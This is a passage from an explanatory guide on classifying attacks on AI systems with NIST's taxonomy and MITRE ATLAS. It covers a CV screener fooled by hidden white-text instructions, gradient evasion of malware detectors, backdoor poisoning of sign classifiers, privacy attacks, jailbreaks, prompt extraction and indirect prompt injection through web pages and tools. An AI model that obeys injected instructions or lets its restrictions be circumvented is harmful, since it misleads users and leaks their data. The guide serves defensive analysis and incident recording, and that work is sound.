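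An analyst could therefore classify the attack in NIST's index as either evasion (NISTAML.022), under predictive AI, or indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), under generative AI. Both are integrity violations, so the choice affects the class but not the property that the applicant violated. In ATLAS, the analyst can use "Evade AI Model" (AML.T0015) for the effect and the indirect form of "LLM Prompt Injection" (AML.T0051.001) for the mechanism. A third technique, "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" (AML.T0068), covers hiding the prompt, for which MITRE gives the example of text in the same colour as the background.

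Small changes to the case show why one label is not enough. If the employer replaces the LLM with a logistic regression model that scores words, the hidden instruction will probably have no effect, because its words have little to do with the job. A hidden list of skills copied from the advertisement might still raise the score. The system's function and the attack's effect are the same as before, but the mechanism is now ordinary evasion.

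If the employer keeps the LLM and the applicant hides the list of skills instead of an instruction, the mechanism is also closer to ordinary evasion. The model follows its owner's instructions correctly but reads false evidence. A defence that looks for hostile instructions would probably miss this version, although the system and the result are the same.

Suppose the applicant hides the original instruction, but the employer asks the LLM for a written summary of each candidate instead of a score. The mechanism is still indirect prompt injection, but "evasion" describes the effect poorly because a summary has no single correct version.

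The analyst should record function and mechanism separately because either can change without the other. The function is what the attacked component does for its owner: give a label or score, produce content, or take actions. The mechanism is how the attacker made it fail. For the CV, the analyst would record the function as "predictive (score)", the mechanism as "indirect prompt injection", and the model type as an LLM.

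If a form allows only one NIST class, indirect prompt injection is the better choice for the CV. It records that the hidden text worked as an instruction, which matters to whoever fixes the system. "Evasion" is a reasonable choice if the purpose is to count how often applicants fool screening systems of every kind. A record with both fields can serve both purposes.

The mechanism field is harder to complete because it needs more evidence. Suppose an employer notices that a weak candidate received 95, but the employer has deleted the CV. The employer knows the system's function, but not the mechanism of the attack or even whether there was one. The analyst should then enter "unknown" rather than guess from the type of model.

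The same combination occurs outside recruitment. In an entry on how malware avoids analysis, MITRE cites a Check Point Research report about malware containing a prompt injection intended to evade AI detection. Detecting malware is a predictive task whatever model the detector uses, but an injected instruction makes sense only against a model that can follow instructions.

### The split in NIST's taxonomy and in ATLAS

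NIST's taxonomy has no separate class for agents. Vassilev and colleagues discuss agent security in less than a page, in the generative half of the report. They treat tools and access to private data as part of the software surrounding a deployed generative model, so they would class an agent that deletes files as a generative system in a dangerous setting.

MITRE does not require the analyst to choose a single type. It gives every ATLAS technique and sub-technique one or more of four platform tags: Enterprise (ordinary business systems), Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. Release 2026.07 has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, and a count of their tags gives these combinations:

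| Platform tags | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise only | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| Predictive, Generative and Agentic | 26 | 23 | 49 |
| Generative and Agentic | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Agentic only | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| All four | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Predictive only | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Predictive and Enterprise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | 77 | 178 |

Of the 178 entries, 119 have the Agentic tag, 92 the Generative tag, 70 the Predictive tag and 61 the Enterprise tag. Many entries have several tags, so these counts overlap. Among the techniques alone, 65 are tagged Agentic, 53 Generative, 35 Predictive and 38 Enterprise.

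In MITRE's scheme, every entry tagged Generative is also tagged Agentic, so any attack that applies to a generative model also applies to an agent. Of the 70 entries for predictive AI, 60 also apply to both generative and agentic AI. Apart from one doubtful case, the entries for predictive AI alone concern evasion, crafting inputs for evasion, and finding out which classes a model can recognise.

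The tags usually describe the attacker's target rather than the attacker's tools. For example, MITRE tags "Generate Deepfakes" as Predictive and Enterprise, even though the attacker uses generative AI, because the fakes deceive people or systems such as face recognition. Obtaining a generative model to help with an attack has only the Enterprise tag. "Deploy AI Agent" is an exception because it has the Agentic tag even though the agent belongs to the attacker.

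Some tags look wrong. MITRE tags the use of stolen session cookies (files that keep a user logged in) as Predictive only, although its description is about chat histories and the control panels of agents. This is probably a mistake, because the parent technique and the closely related technique of stealing the cookies both have the Enterprise tag. A missing tag is also weak evidence that an attack cannot work on a given kind of system. For example, the sub-technique for inserting a backdoor trigger is tagged Predictive only, but the one for poisoning a model, which plants the backdoor, is tagged for all three kinds of AI. NIST's index also includes backdoor poisoning for generative models.

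The CV case shows how relying on one tag can hide relevant attacks. ATLAS tags "Evade AI Model" as Predictive only, and tags indirect prompt injection and prompt obfuscation as both Generative and Agentic. An analyst who filters by "Predictive AI" because the system outputs a score will miss the prompt injection and obfuscation entries, which describe the mechanism of the attack. An analyst who filters by "Generative AI" because the model is an LLM will miss "Evade AI Model", which describes the effect. Analysts should search under both "Predictive AI" and "Generative AI" for any component that uses a generative model to make predictions.

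### Whether agents are a third kind

Zenity argues for treating agents separately because traditional threat models were based on the assumptions that a person starts each task and that applications stay the same, whereas agents call tools, fetch data as needed and operate continuously across several systems. Zenity has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

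The best evidence that agents are a third kind of target is an attack that succeeds even when the generative model chooses the right tool and writes the right message. MITRE describes an email tool that sends each message as requested but secretly adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. According to MITRE, this kind of tool poisoning does not require the model to interpret or follow a malicious instruction. It therefore fits poorly in a taxonomy of ways to mislead generative models. MITRE grades it Realized, so it is not only a laboratory result.

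However, if the fault is in the tool's code, the same example can be seen as a conventional software attack that happens to involve an agent, since an ordinary program that used the tool would leak the same emails. MITRE comes close to this view in its description of the parent technique, which covers tool poisoning in general. It says that software that only uses an agent tool's package to deliver ordinary malware may be better described as a malicious package.

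The ATLAS tags can also support either side. The 27 agent-only entries suggest that agents have weaknesses of their own, in their tools, configuration files and permissions. But the other 92 entries with the Agentic tag also apply to generative models, as one would expect if an agent is a generative model with more access. These shared entries include some attacks that might seem specific to agents. For instance, an attacker can plant instructions in a model's memory that affect later conversations. MITRE tags this as both Generative and Agentic, since ordinary chatbots can have memory too.

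The number of agent-only entries also depends on which systems people have studied. MITRE created 26 of the 27 on or after 30 September 2025, whereas eight of the nine predictive-only entries date from May 2021 and the ninth is the doubtful one about cookies. MITRE (2026) deliberately widened its coverage of agents and LLMs, so the growth reflects that effort as well as any change in what attackers do. The totals therefore don't measure how vulnerable each kind of system is.

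Treating agents as a third kind of target is also difficult because the boundary is gradual. Suppose a chatbot's software searches a company's documents before every answer and adds the results to the prompt. The model has not chosen any action, so this is not an agent. If the model decides when to search, reads the results and decides whether to search again, it is an agent, though a simple one. Both systems may expose exactly the same documents. MITRE draws a similar line when it tags collecting data from a document database as Generative and Agentic, but collecting data through an agent's tools as Agentic only. An agent that can only search is also much less dangerous than one that can make payments, so an incident team would learn more from a list of the system's permissions than from the label "agent".

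Separating function from mechanism makes the dispute easier to settle. Taking actions is a different function from giving a score or producing content, and it should have its own value in the record because a successful attacker can obtain different things. But a new function does not imply a new mechanism. If the CV screener could also send invitations, the same white text might lead it to invite the applicant to an interview, and the mechanism would still be indirect prompt injection.

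This also covers machines that act without a generative model. A warehouse robot may use a predictive model to choose one of five movements from a camera image. It is not an agent in the sense usually used in security taxonomies, and most of the agent-only entries in ATLAS, which concern things like tool definitions and configuration files, would not help much with it. If someone alters the floor markings so that the robot turns the wrong way, the target's function is taking actions and the attack's mechanism is evasion.

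For an agent built on an LLM, the analyst can start in the generative half of NIST's taxonomy, search ATLAS under both the Generative and Agentic tags, and record what the agent had permission to do. If the fault is in a tool's code, as with the email tool, the analyst should record the mechanism as "conventional software", even though an agent called the tool.

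## Classifying an attack on a predictive model

An analyst can place most attacks on a predictive model in NIST's taxonomy by answering four questions in order. Did the attacker act during training, deployment or both? Did they want to make the system useless, make it give a wrong answer that suits them, or learn secret information? What could they change or use? If they added training examples, could they choose the labels?

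The six capabilities on NIST's diagram cover the last two questions. Training data control means inserting or altering training examples. Model control means changing the parameters, as a hostile participant can do in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server. Test data control means altering inputs at deployment. Source code control means changing the learning software, including any outside library it uses. Query access means sending the model inputs and seeing its outputs. Label limit means the attacker can't choose the labels.

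| Goal | What the attacker controls | Class | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Training data and labels | Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 |
| Availability | Training data, with the label limit | Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 |
| Availability | Model | Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 |
| Availability | Query access | Energy-latency | NISTAML.014 |
| Integrity | Test data | Evasion | NISTAML.022 |
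| Integrity | Test data, with only query access to the model | Black-box evasion | NISTAML.025 |
| Integrity | Training data | Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 |
| Integrity | Training data, with the label limit | Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 |
| Integrity | Training and test data, or source code | Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 |
| Integrity | Training and test data, with the label limit | Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 |
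| Integrity | Model | Model poisoning | NISTAML.026 |
| Privacy | Query access | Model extraction | NISTAML.031 |
| Privacy | Query access | Reconstruction | NISTAML.032 |
| Privacy | Query access | Membership inference | NISTAML.033 |
| Privacy | Query access | Property inference | NISTAML.034 |
| Supply chain | Model, through a supplier | Model poisoning | NISTAML.051 |

A merchant might corrupt a spam filter's training so that it blocks one message from a competitor. NIST's taxonomy classifies this attack as targeted poisoning. The merchant acts during training, his goal counts as an integrity violation, and he controls some of the training data. If the filter learns from users who click "report spam" and he has registered a hundred accounts, he controls labels too.

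If the filter's owner employs people to label the messages, the label limit applies, and both targeted poisoning and clean-label poisoning fit. The table doesn't show which to choose. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning under the label limit, because the attack is easy for someone who controls the labels. "Targeted poisoning" is therefore the better class for the merchant's attack, with a note that he did not control the labels.

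In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) say that such overlaps make NIST's taxonomy hard for practitioners to use. They combine five of NIST's poisoning classes into one, called data poisoning. This resolves the overlap in the merchant's case, but the class no longer shows what he needed to succeed, which a defender would want to know.

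### Evasion

Researchers usually write evasion as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the attacker's change. The loss L, which training makes small, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change that makes L large. The limit ε stops the attacker from replacing the input with a different one. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.

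The size of a change, ‖δ‖, depends on how one measures it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel of a photograph slightly. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change. The ℓ0 measure counts how many features changed. A small black sticker on a road sign is a small change by ℓ0 but a large one by ℓ∞.

A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose a detector has 1,000 features, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. It calls anything with a score above zero malicious, and one file scores 0.4. The attacker moves every feature by 0.05, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative, so that all the changes lower the score. The total shift is

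$$1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

and the score falls from 0.4 to −0.1. The detector now passes the file, although no feature has moved by more than 0.05.

The direction of the changes matters more than their size. If the attacker moved each feature up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel out. The score would typically shift by about 0.016 (0.0005 times the square root of 1,000), far below the margin of 0.4. The number of features matters too. With 100 features and the same weights, even a perfectly directed attack would shift the score by only 0.05. Images have many thousands of features, which helps explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool.

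A neural network has no single list of weights that gives the effect of changing each part of any input, but its gradient gives those effects for small changes to a particular input. The fast gradient sign method changes the input once, as in the example. Projected gradient descent makes many smaller changes and, after each one, brings the total change back within the limit if it has exceeded it.

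#### Three ways to find the direction

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate the gradient. This is plain evasion, NISTAML.022.

A query-based attacker has to learn how to change the input from the model's outputs. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can make small changes and see whether the score moves. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes for a point close to the original input. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This attack belongs to the class black-box evasion (NISTAML.025).

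In a transferred attack, the attacker calculates the gradient on a substitute model and sends the finished input to the real target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues mention transfer among the black-box methods but discuss it in a separate section that has no identifier. NISTAML.025 (black-box evasion) is the natural choice if the attacker lacked the real model's parameters. The record should add the word "transferred", since a limit on queries would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one. If nobody knows how the attacker found the change to the input, NISTAML.022 (evasion) is safer because it includes black-box evasion.

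#### Where the formula fits badly

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) criticises most work on evasion for unrealistically assuming that attackers change features directly, that features are continuous, and that a norm limits the change. These assumptions are reasonable for digital photographs but much less so for text and software. An attacker can't change a word by 0.05, and has to alter a program itself, rather than a detector's list of its features, while keeping the program working.

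The size limit also loses its purpose in malware detection. In image research, keeping the change small ensures that a person would still give the picture its original label, but a person's opinion doesn't determine whether a file is malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) points out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still valid malware if it does its damage. An attack therefore counts as evasion if the attacker altered an input at deployment and the trained model got it wrong, even if the change was large or obvious.

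### A malware file that gets past Gmail

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied how a criminal might send malware through Gmail. Gmail first compares an attachment with known malware. If it finds no match, a model called Magika identifies the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika reads three 512-byte blocks, from the beginning, middle and end of the file.

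The researchers attacked Magika instead of the scanners. If Magika misclassifies a PDF as a Windows program, the scanner for malicious PDFs never receives it. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters at the time, so the researchers could calculate gradients on their own computers. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misclassify files in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also showed that such files could evade the whole pipeline.

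This is how an analyst would classify the attack:

1. **Stage.** The researchers altered files after Magika had been trained, so the attack took place at deployment.
2. **Goal.** They wanted a wrong answer that suited them. This is an integrity violation, both for Magika, which named the wrong file type, and for Gmail, which delivered malware.
3. **Control.** They could change the contents of the attachment, which is test data control.
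4. **Labels.** They added nothing to the training data, so this question does not arise.

The attack is evasion, and its identifier is NISTAML.022 because the researchers had the model's parameters. The record should also name Magika as the component that failed. Otherwise an engineer might spend weeks improving the PDF scanner, which never received the file.

Google then deployed a defence that relies on keeping some information about the model secret. Against the defended model, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. Such an attacker would have to query the model or transfer an attack from another model, so using the same kind of altered attachment would now count as black-box evasion.

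As with the spam in the inbox, the file alone may not show at which stage the attacker acted. If the criminal had uploaded it to a service that collects samples for training detectors, the attack might have been poisoning. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies altered malware used for both evasion and poisoning.

The label "evasion" also doesn't indicate how well an attack works. The same work cites an evasion attack that automatically alters programs, which got 68.64% of its malware past one detector and only 13.32% past another.

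### How well the best image classifiers resist

Researchers have measured resistance to evasion most thoroughly for images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still label correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its specially hardened models with ordinary ones. These are the most robust model in each category and the best ordinary model for the same images:

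| Images and permitted change | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 up to 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ up to 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The best ImageNet model misclassifies more than a third of the pictures when the attacker can change each value by up to 4.

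Developers made these models resistant through adversarial training, which involves generating altered examples during training and teaching the model their correct labels. This training makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the category. This range is approximate because about half of the comparisons used a similar design when no figure existed for the exact one.

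The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The figures are the best published there by mid-2026, but someone may have built a better model without submitting it.

Robustness results apply only to the stated kind and size of change, so a claim that a classifier "resists evasion" means little unless it specifies both. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a small network on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%. The network's robust accuracy was 46.95% when changes were limited to 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that 16 models, tested against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, had worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

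Older claims of robustness deserve particular suspicion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and bypassed seven of them. Many had made the gradient hard to calculate without removing the model's mistakes, so gradient-based tests failed to find those mistakes and the defence looked strong. Later tests of more than 50 hardened models with AutoAttack often showed that the published robust accuracy was over 10 points too high.

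### How real attackers evade models

MITRE gives "Evade AI Model" its highest maturity grade, Realized, and some known cases are large. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, used deepfakes or showed the camera pictures of somebody else. In 2022, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues classify all of these attacks as evasion.

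An attack can be as simple as wearing a wig, which requires no calculus. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers typically use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against sophisticated attacks a priority. In their slides for the paper's presentation (2023), they say they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

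They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. (Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600.) Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers picked out 100 pages that seemed designed to evade the model, and found that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

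Academic papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which leaves out the attackers' time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also have more than one layer. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has early layers that block attacks at scale, including repeated queries, and an attacker has to get past every layer.

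The phishing study has a serious weakness, though, because the researchers looked only at pages that the model was uncertain about. A good gradient attack can make a model confidently classify a phishing page as harmless, and the study would have missed such a page. So while the study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, it is weak evidence that gradient attacks are absent. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

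Later work has mostly supported them without adding much field data. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons gradient attacks are poorly suited to intrusion detectors: outsiders can't see the model's gradients, can't easily query it, and can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. It also repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using such an attack, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than establishing it independently.

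The Gmail study is the best reason to think that real gradient attacks could become more common. Nasr and colleagues agree that they are very rare and repeat the usual explanation that some other method is normally easier. For Gmail, however, calculating gradients on a public model was easier than disguising malware from a specialist scanner. Researchers carried out that attack with permission, so it shows that criminals could use the method but isn't evidence that they have. Companies that build public models into their security systems should probably still take it seriously.

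MITRE's ATLAS grades the use of ready-made software for attacking AI as Realized, but its description of that technique includes tools that weren't designed to attack AI. The grade alone therefore doesn't show that attackers have used purpose-built tools. An incident record that classifies an attack as "evasion" should have a second field for the method, such as "gradient", "queries" or "manual disguise", though the entry will often have to be "unknown".

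### Poisoning

A poisoner doesn't choose the model's parameters directly. They choose some of the examples, and the training algorithm does the rest. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{P}\; A(w_P) \quad \text{where} \quad w_P = \arg\min_{w}\; L(D \cup P;\, w)$$

D is the legitimate training data, P is the data the attacker contributes, and w_P is the set of parameters learned from both. A measures how well the resulting model meets the attacker's goal. The classes of poisoning differ mainly in A and in the limits on P.

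Availability poisoning increases a model's error on inputs in general. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 how an attacker could send a spam filter spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. The attacker needs only control over the training data, but the owner can usually notice the attack because the filter's measured accuracy drops.

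In targeted poisoning, the attacker aims to change the model's answers to a few chosen inputs. This requires only control of training data, and the model's overall accuracy may barely change. Subpopulation poisoning affects a whole group of similar inputs, such as all messages from one region, so it falls between targeted poisoning and availability poisoning, which degrades the model as a whole. NIST's report discusses it under targeted poisoning.

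In backdoor poisoning, A depends on the model's answers to inputs that contain the trigger. The model's answers to all other inputs should stay normal.

Any of these attacks can be "clean-label", which means that P is limited because the attacker doesn't control the labels. For example, anyone can submit files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, but the labels that developers train on come from antivirus programs and other outside methods. MITRE has recorded a case in which someone submitted many similar variants of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, which caused that ransomware family to be misclassified. Attackers who can't control labels usually need more poisoned examples, but this scenario is more realistic.

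#### Why backdoors need both kinds of data

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker plants the backdoor through the training data, then normally has to add the trigger to the test input, because the backdoor does nothing without it. An evasion attack requires control of only the test data, because it exploits mistakes the model already makes. Targeted poisoning requires control of only the training data, because it trains the model to get a chosen input wrong without any change to that input.

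Targeted poisoning best fits the attack by the spammer who prepares a filter for next month's advertisement. Although the spammer writes both the training messages and the advertisement, they add no trigger to the advertisement, so the attack doesn't require any change to the test data.

The rule needs some qualification. An attacker with source code control can plant a backdoor without touching the training data, as NIST's own diagram shows. The attacker also does not always have to supply the trigger. Wenger and colleagues poisoned face recognition systems so that everyday objects such as sunglasses acted as triggers, and a stranger who wore the right pair could set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker needs test data control to use a backdoor reliably, which is a slightly weaker claim than NIST's.

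### A traffic-sign dataset with planted triggers

Suppose a company trains a model to read road signs for cars. An engineer finds several hundred training photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, all labeled "speed limit". The model learns to connect the square with the wrong label, and later misreads any sign that has one. Gu and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2017 under the name BadNets.

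The attacker altered the training data and its labels, so the attack began in training. It will take effect at deployment, when a yellow square appears on a real sign. The goal is an integrity violation, because the model should work normally except where the attacker wants a mistake. The attacker controls training data, labels and, by sticking squares on signs, test data. The attack is therefore classified as backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023).

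If the attacker could upload photographs but the company's staff labeled them, the attacker might have put yellow squares on genuine speed limit signs. Every label would be correct, but the model could still learn to associate yellow squares with speed limit signs and misclassify a stop sign that has one. This attack is a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021), and an engineer who checked only for wrong labels would miss it.

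The class also depends on how the backdoor got into the company's model. If the company had bought a finished model with the backdoor inside, the attack would be model poisoning, under either integrity (NISTAML.026) or supply chain (NISTAML.051). If it had bought the poisoned photographs, the attack would still be backdoor poisoning, because NIST's supply chain heading for predictive AI lists only model poisoning.

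An attack is hardest to classify when the analyst starts with a misread sign instead of a suspicious dataset. Suppose a car has driven past a stop sign with a sticker on it, and nobody has checked the training data. The cause could be a backdoor or evasion. Eykholt and colleagues fooled a sign classifier with black and white stickers without touching its training. The analyst should search the training data for the sticker and show the same sign to a model trained on data from a trusted source. Evasion is more likely if that model makes the same mistake. A correct reading makes a backdoor more likely but not certain, because evasion attacks don't always transfer between models. Khaddaj and colleagues have shown that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. Sometimes the analyst should therefore record the attack as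 "integrity violation, class undetermined".

### Reconstruction and property inference

Four of NIST's classes of attack on predictive AI expose confidential information. Membership inference reveals whether a known record was in the training data, and model extraction copies the model. The other two, reconstruction and property inference, are easy to confuse because both reveal new facts about the training data.

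Reconstruction recovers the data of individuals, in the simplest case by subtraction. If a company reports that its ten employees earn £410,000 in total, and that the nine who remain after one leaves earn £360,000, the person who left earned £50,000. Dinur and Nissim showed how to recover private records from large numbers of such statistics, and later researchers have done similar things with trained models. Haim and colleagues, for instance, recovered training examples from the parameters of a neural network with two output classes. Their attack needs access to the parameters, which is more than the query access that NIST's diagram connects with reconstruction.

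The class also includes attacks that recover less than a full data record. Model inversion produces a typical example of one of the model's classes, such as a face resembling a person whom a recognition system can identify by name, but doesn't recover an actual photograph. Attribute inference uses details the attacker already knows about a person to infer a sensitive one. NIST's index has no separate entry for either, and Kiribuchi and colleagues match both to NISTAML.032. An attack record with that identifier should therefore state what the attacker recovered.

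Property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole. Suppose a competitor wants to know what share of the customers in a bank's training data had defaulted on a loan. They could train some models on data with a 5% default rate and others on data with a 20% rate, then see which group the bank's model resembles more closely. They would learn something the bank would rather keep private, though nothing about any particular customer.

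Some attackers combine classes. Mahloujifar and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues each found that an attacker who first poisons the training data can infer a property of that data more effectively. The record then needs two labels, one for the poisoning and one for the inference. Evidence of privacy attacks outside the laboratory is uneven. MITRE grades model extraction as Realized, but model inversion and membership inference only as Feasible. It includes inferring global characteristics of the training data under membership inference.

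## Classifying an attack on a generative model or an agent

An analyst can classify most attacks on a generative model by asking who supplied the hostile text, what the attack violated, and what the model had access to. These questions differ from the ones for predictive models because a generative system can produce almost anything, takes instructions and data in the same form, often reads other people's material while it runs, and may be connected to software that acts on its answers.

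### What generation adds

Unlike a spam filter, which only labels messages as spam or not spam, a chatbot can produce text that its owner wants nobody to have, such as working malware. Owners therefore add restrictions, and NIST's taxonomy classifies getting past them as a separate attacker goal, called misuse enablement.

For misuse enablement, Vassilev and colleagues count only technical restrictions, such as safety training and the system prompt (instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text). They don't count clauses in the terms of service. The attacker succeeds as soon as the model produces the forbidden output, so a user who obtains malware has achieved misuse enablement even if they never run it.

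NIST's other addition, resource control, follows from the way these systems build their inputs. A spam filter classifies an email written entirely by its sender, whereas a chatbot that searches the web before answering works from the developer's instructions, the user's question and the pages the search returned. Someone who owns one of those pages controls part of the input to another person's request without needing an account with the service, and the person who asked the question is often the victim.

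A model receives the text of a web page in the same stream as the developer's instructions, so a sentence on the page can work as an instruction and not only as information. This makes resource control more useful to an attacker.

The harm depends on what happens to the output. If a person reads it, the attacker can mislead them. If software uses it to build a command, the attacker may be able to choose the command. With an agent, each output can trigger an action, and the result of that action goes into the next input. A page that an agent opens at one step can therefore change the agent's actions at every later step.

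### Asking the three questions

The analyst should first check whether the attacker used text. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which the attacker retrains the model, instead requires control of the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open model has this control, and customers of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service may have it too.

If the attacker used text, the next step is to find out who supplied it. If the system's own user did, the attack is a direct prompting attack, which requires only query access. If a third party placed the text in something the model reads, the attack is indirect prompt injection, which requires resource control. The property the attack violated then identifies the attacker's goal. What the model had access to rarely changes the main class, but it shows how much harm was possible and, for privacy attacks, can point to a more specific identifier.

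| Who supplied the text | What the attack violated | Class | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A restriction on outputs | Direct prompting attack, usually a jailbreak | NISTAML.018 |
| User | Integrity, for example by misdirecting a tool | Direct prompting attack | NISTAML.018 |
| User | Privacy of the system prompt | Prompt extraction | NISTAML.035 |
| User | Privacy of other information the model has seen | Data extraction | NISTAML.038 |
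| Third party | Availability | Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 |
| Third party | Integrity | Indirect prompt injection, with misaligned outputs | NISTAML.015 and .027 |
| Third party | Privacy of something the model can reach | Indirect prompt injection, compromising connected resources | NISTAML.015 and .039 |
| Third party | Privacy of something the user reveals in conversation | Indirect prompt injection, leaking information from user interactions | NISTAML.015 and .036 |
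| Nobody, because the attacker retrained the model | A restriction on outputs | Fine-tuning circumvention | None |

In the case of the email assistant that sent a stranger its owner's address book, a third party supplied the hidden instructions, the attack violated privacy, and the model had access to the address book and a tool for sending mail. The record should therefore contain NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.039. If the instructions had led the assistant to persuade the owner to reveal her date of birth and then pass it on, the second identifier would be NISTAML.036.

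NIST's index lists NISTAML.018 as "prompt injection", but the body of the report uses that identifier for direct prompting attacks. The index also omits two identifiers that appear in the body. NISTAML.016 covers attacks on availability through indirect injection, and NISTAML.017 covers injected instructions that make the model do a time-consuming task before it answers.

It isn't always obvious whether the attacker is the user or a third party. Suppose a user puts hostile text on his own website and asks a chatbot to read the page. "Direct prompting attack" is a better label for this than "indirect prompt injection", because the person who planted the text also asked for the output. His resource control suggests indirect prompt injection, but Vassilev and colleagues reserve that class for attacks by a third party. The record should still mention the web page, because a filter that checks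 only typed messages would have missed the attack.

MITRE describes a harder case, an agent in a workplace chat channel, where one participant's message can change how the agent later responds to everyone else. All the participants are users, so a workable rule is to treat the person whose request the agent was carrying out when the harm occurred as "the user". If Amir posts a message that makes the agent leak Beth's files when she asks for a summary, Amir is a third party to Beth's request, and the attack is indirect. Some agents start work without any request, for example whenever an email arrives. ATLAS has a separate sub-technique, "Triggered", for injections that such an event sets off, while NIST's taxonomy classes them as indirect.

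### How the prompting attacks fit together

NIST's glossary defines these terms by different features, so some of them overlap.

| Term | What defines it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting attack | The system's main user carries it out through queries | A broad class |
| Prompt injection | It exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the developer | A broad class |
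| Direct prompt injection | The user supplies the untrusted text | Inside both broad classes |
| Indirect prompt injection | The text arrives through a resource that the attacker controls | Inside prompt injection |
| Jailbreak | The user aims to get past restrictions on the model's outputs | Inside direct prompting attacks |
| Prompt extraction | The attacker tries to reveal the system prompt or other hidden text in the model's input | Usually a direct prompting attack |
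| Fine-tuning circumvention | The attacker retrains the model to remove refusals or other safety measures | Outside both, because it needs control of the model |

A jailbreak is not always a prompt injection. Someone who runs a downloaded model without a system prompt and gets it to answer requests it was trained to refuse has jailbroken it, but this is not prompt injection because there was no trusted prompt to override. A pupil who gets a poem from a chatbot that its developer restricted to mathematics has done both, because the restriction was in the system prompt.

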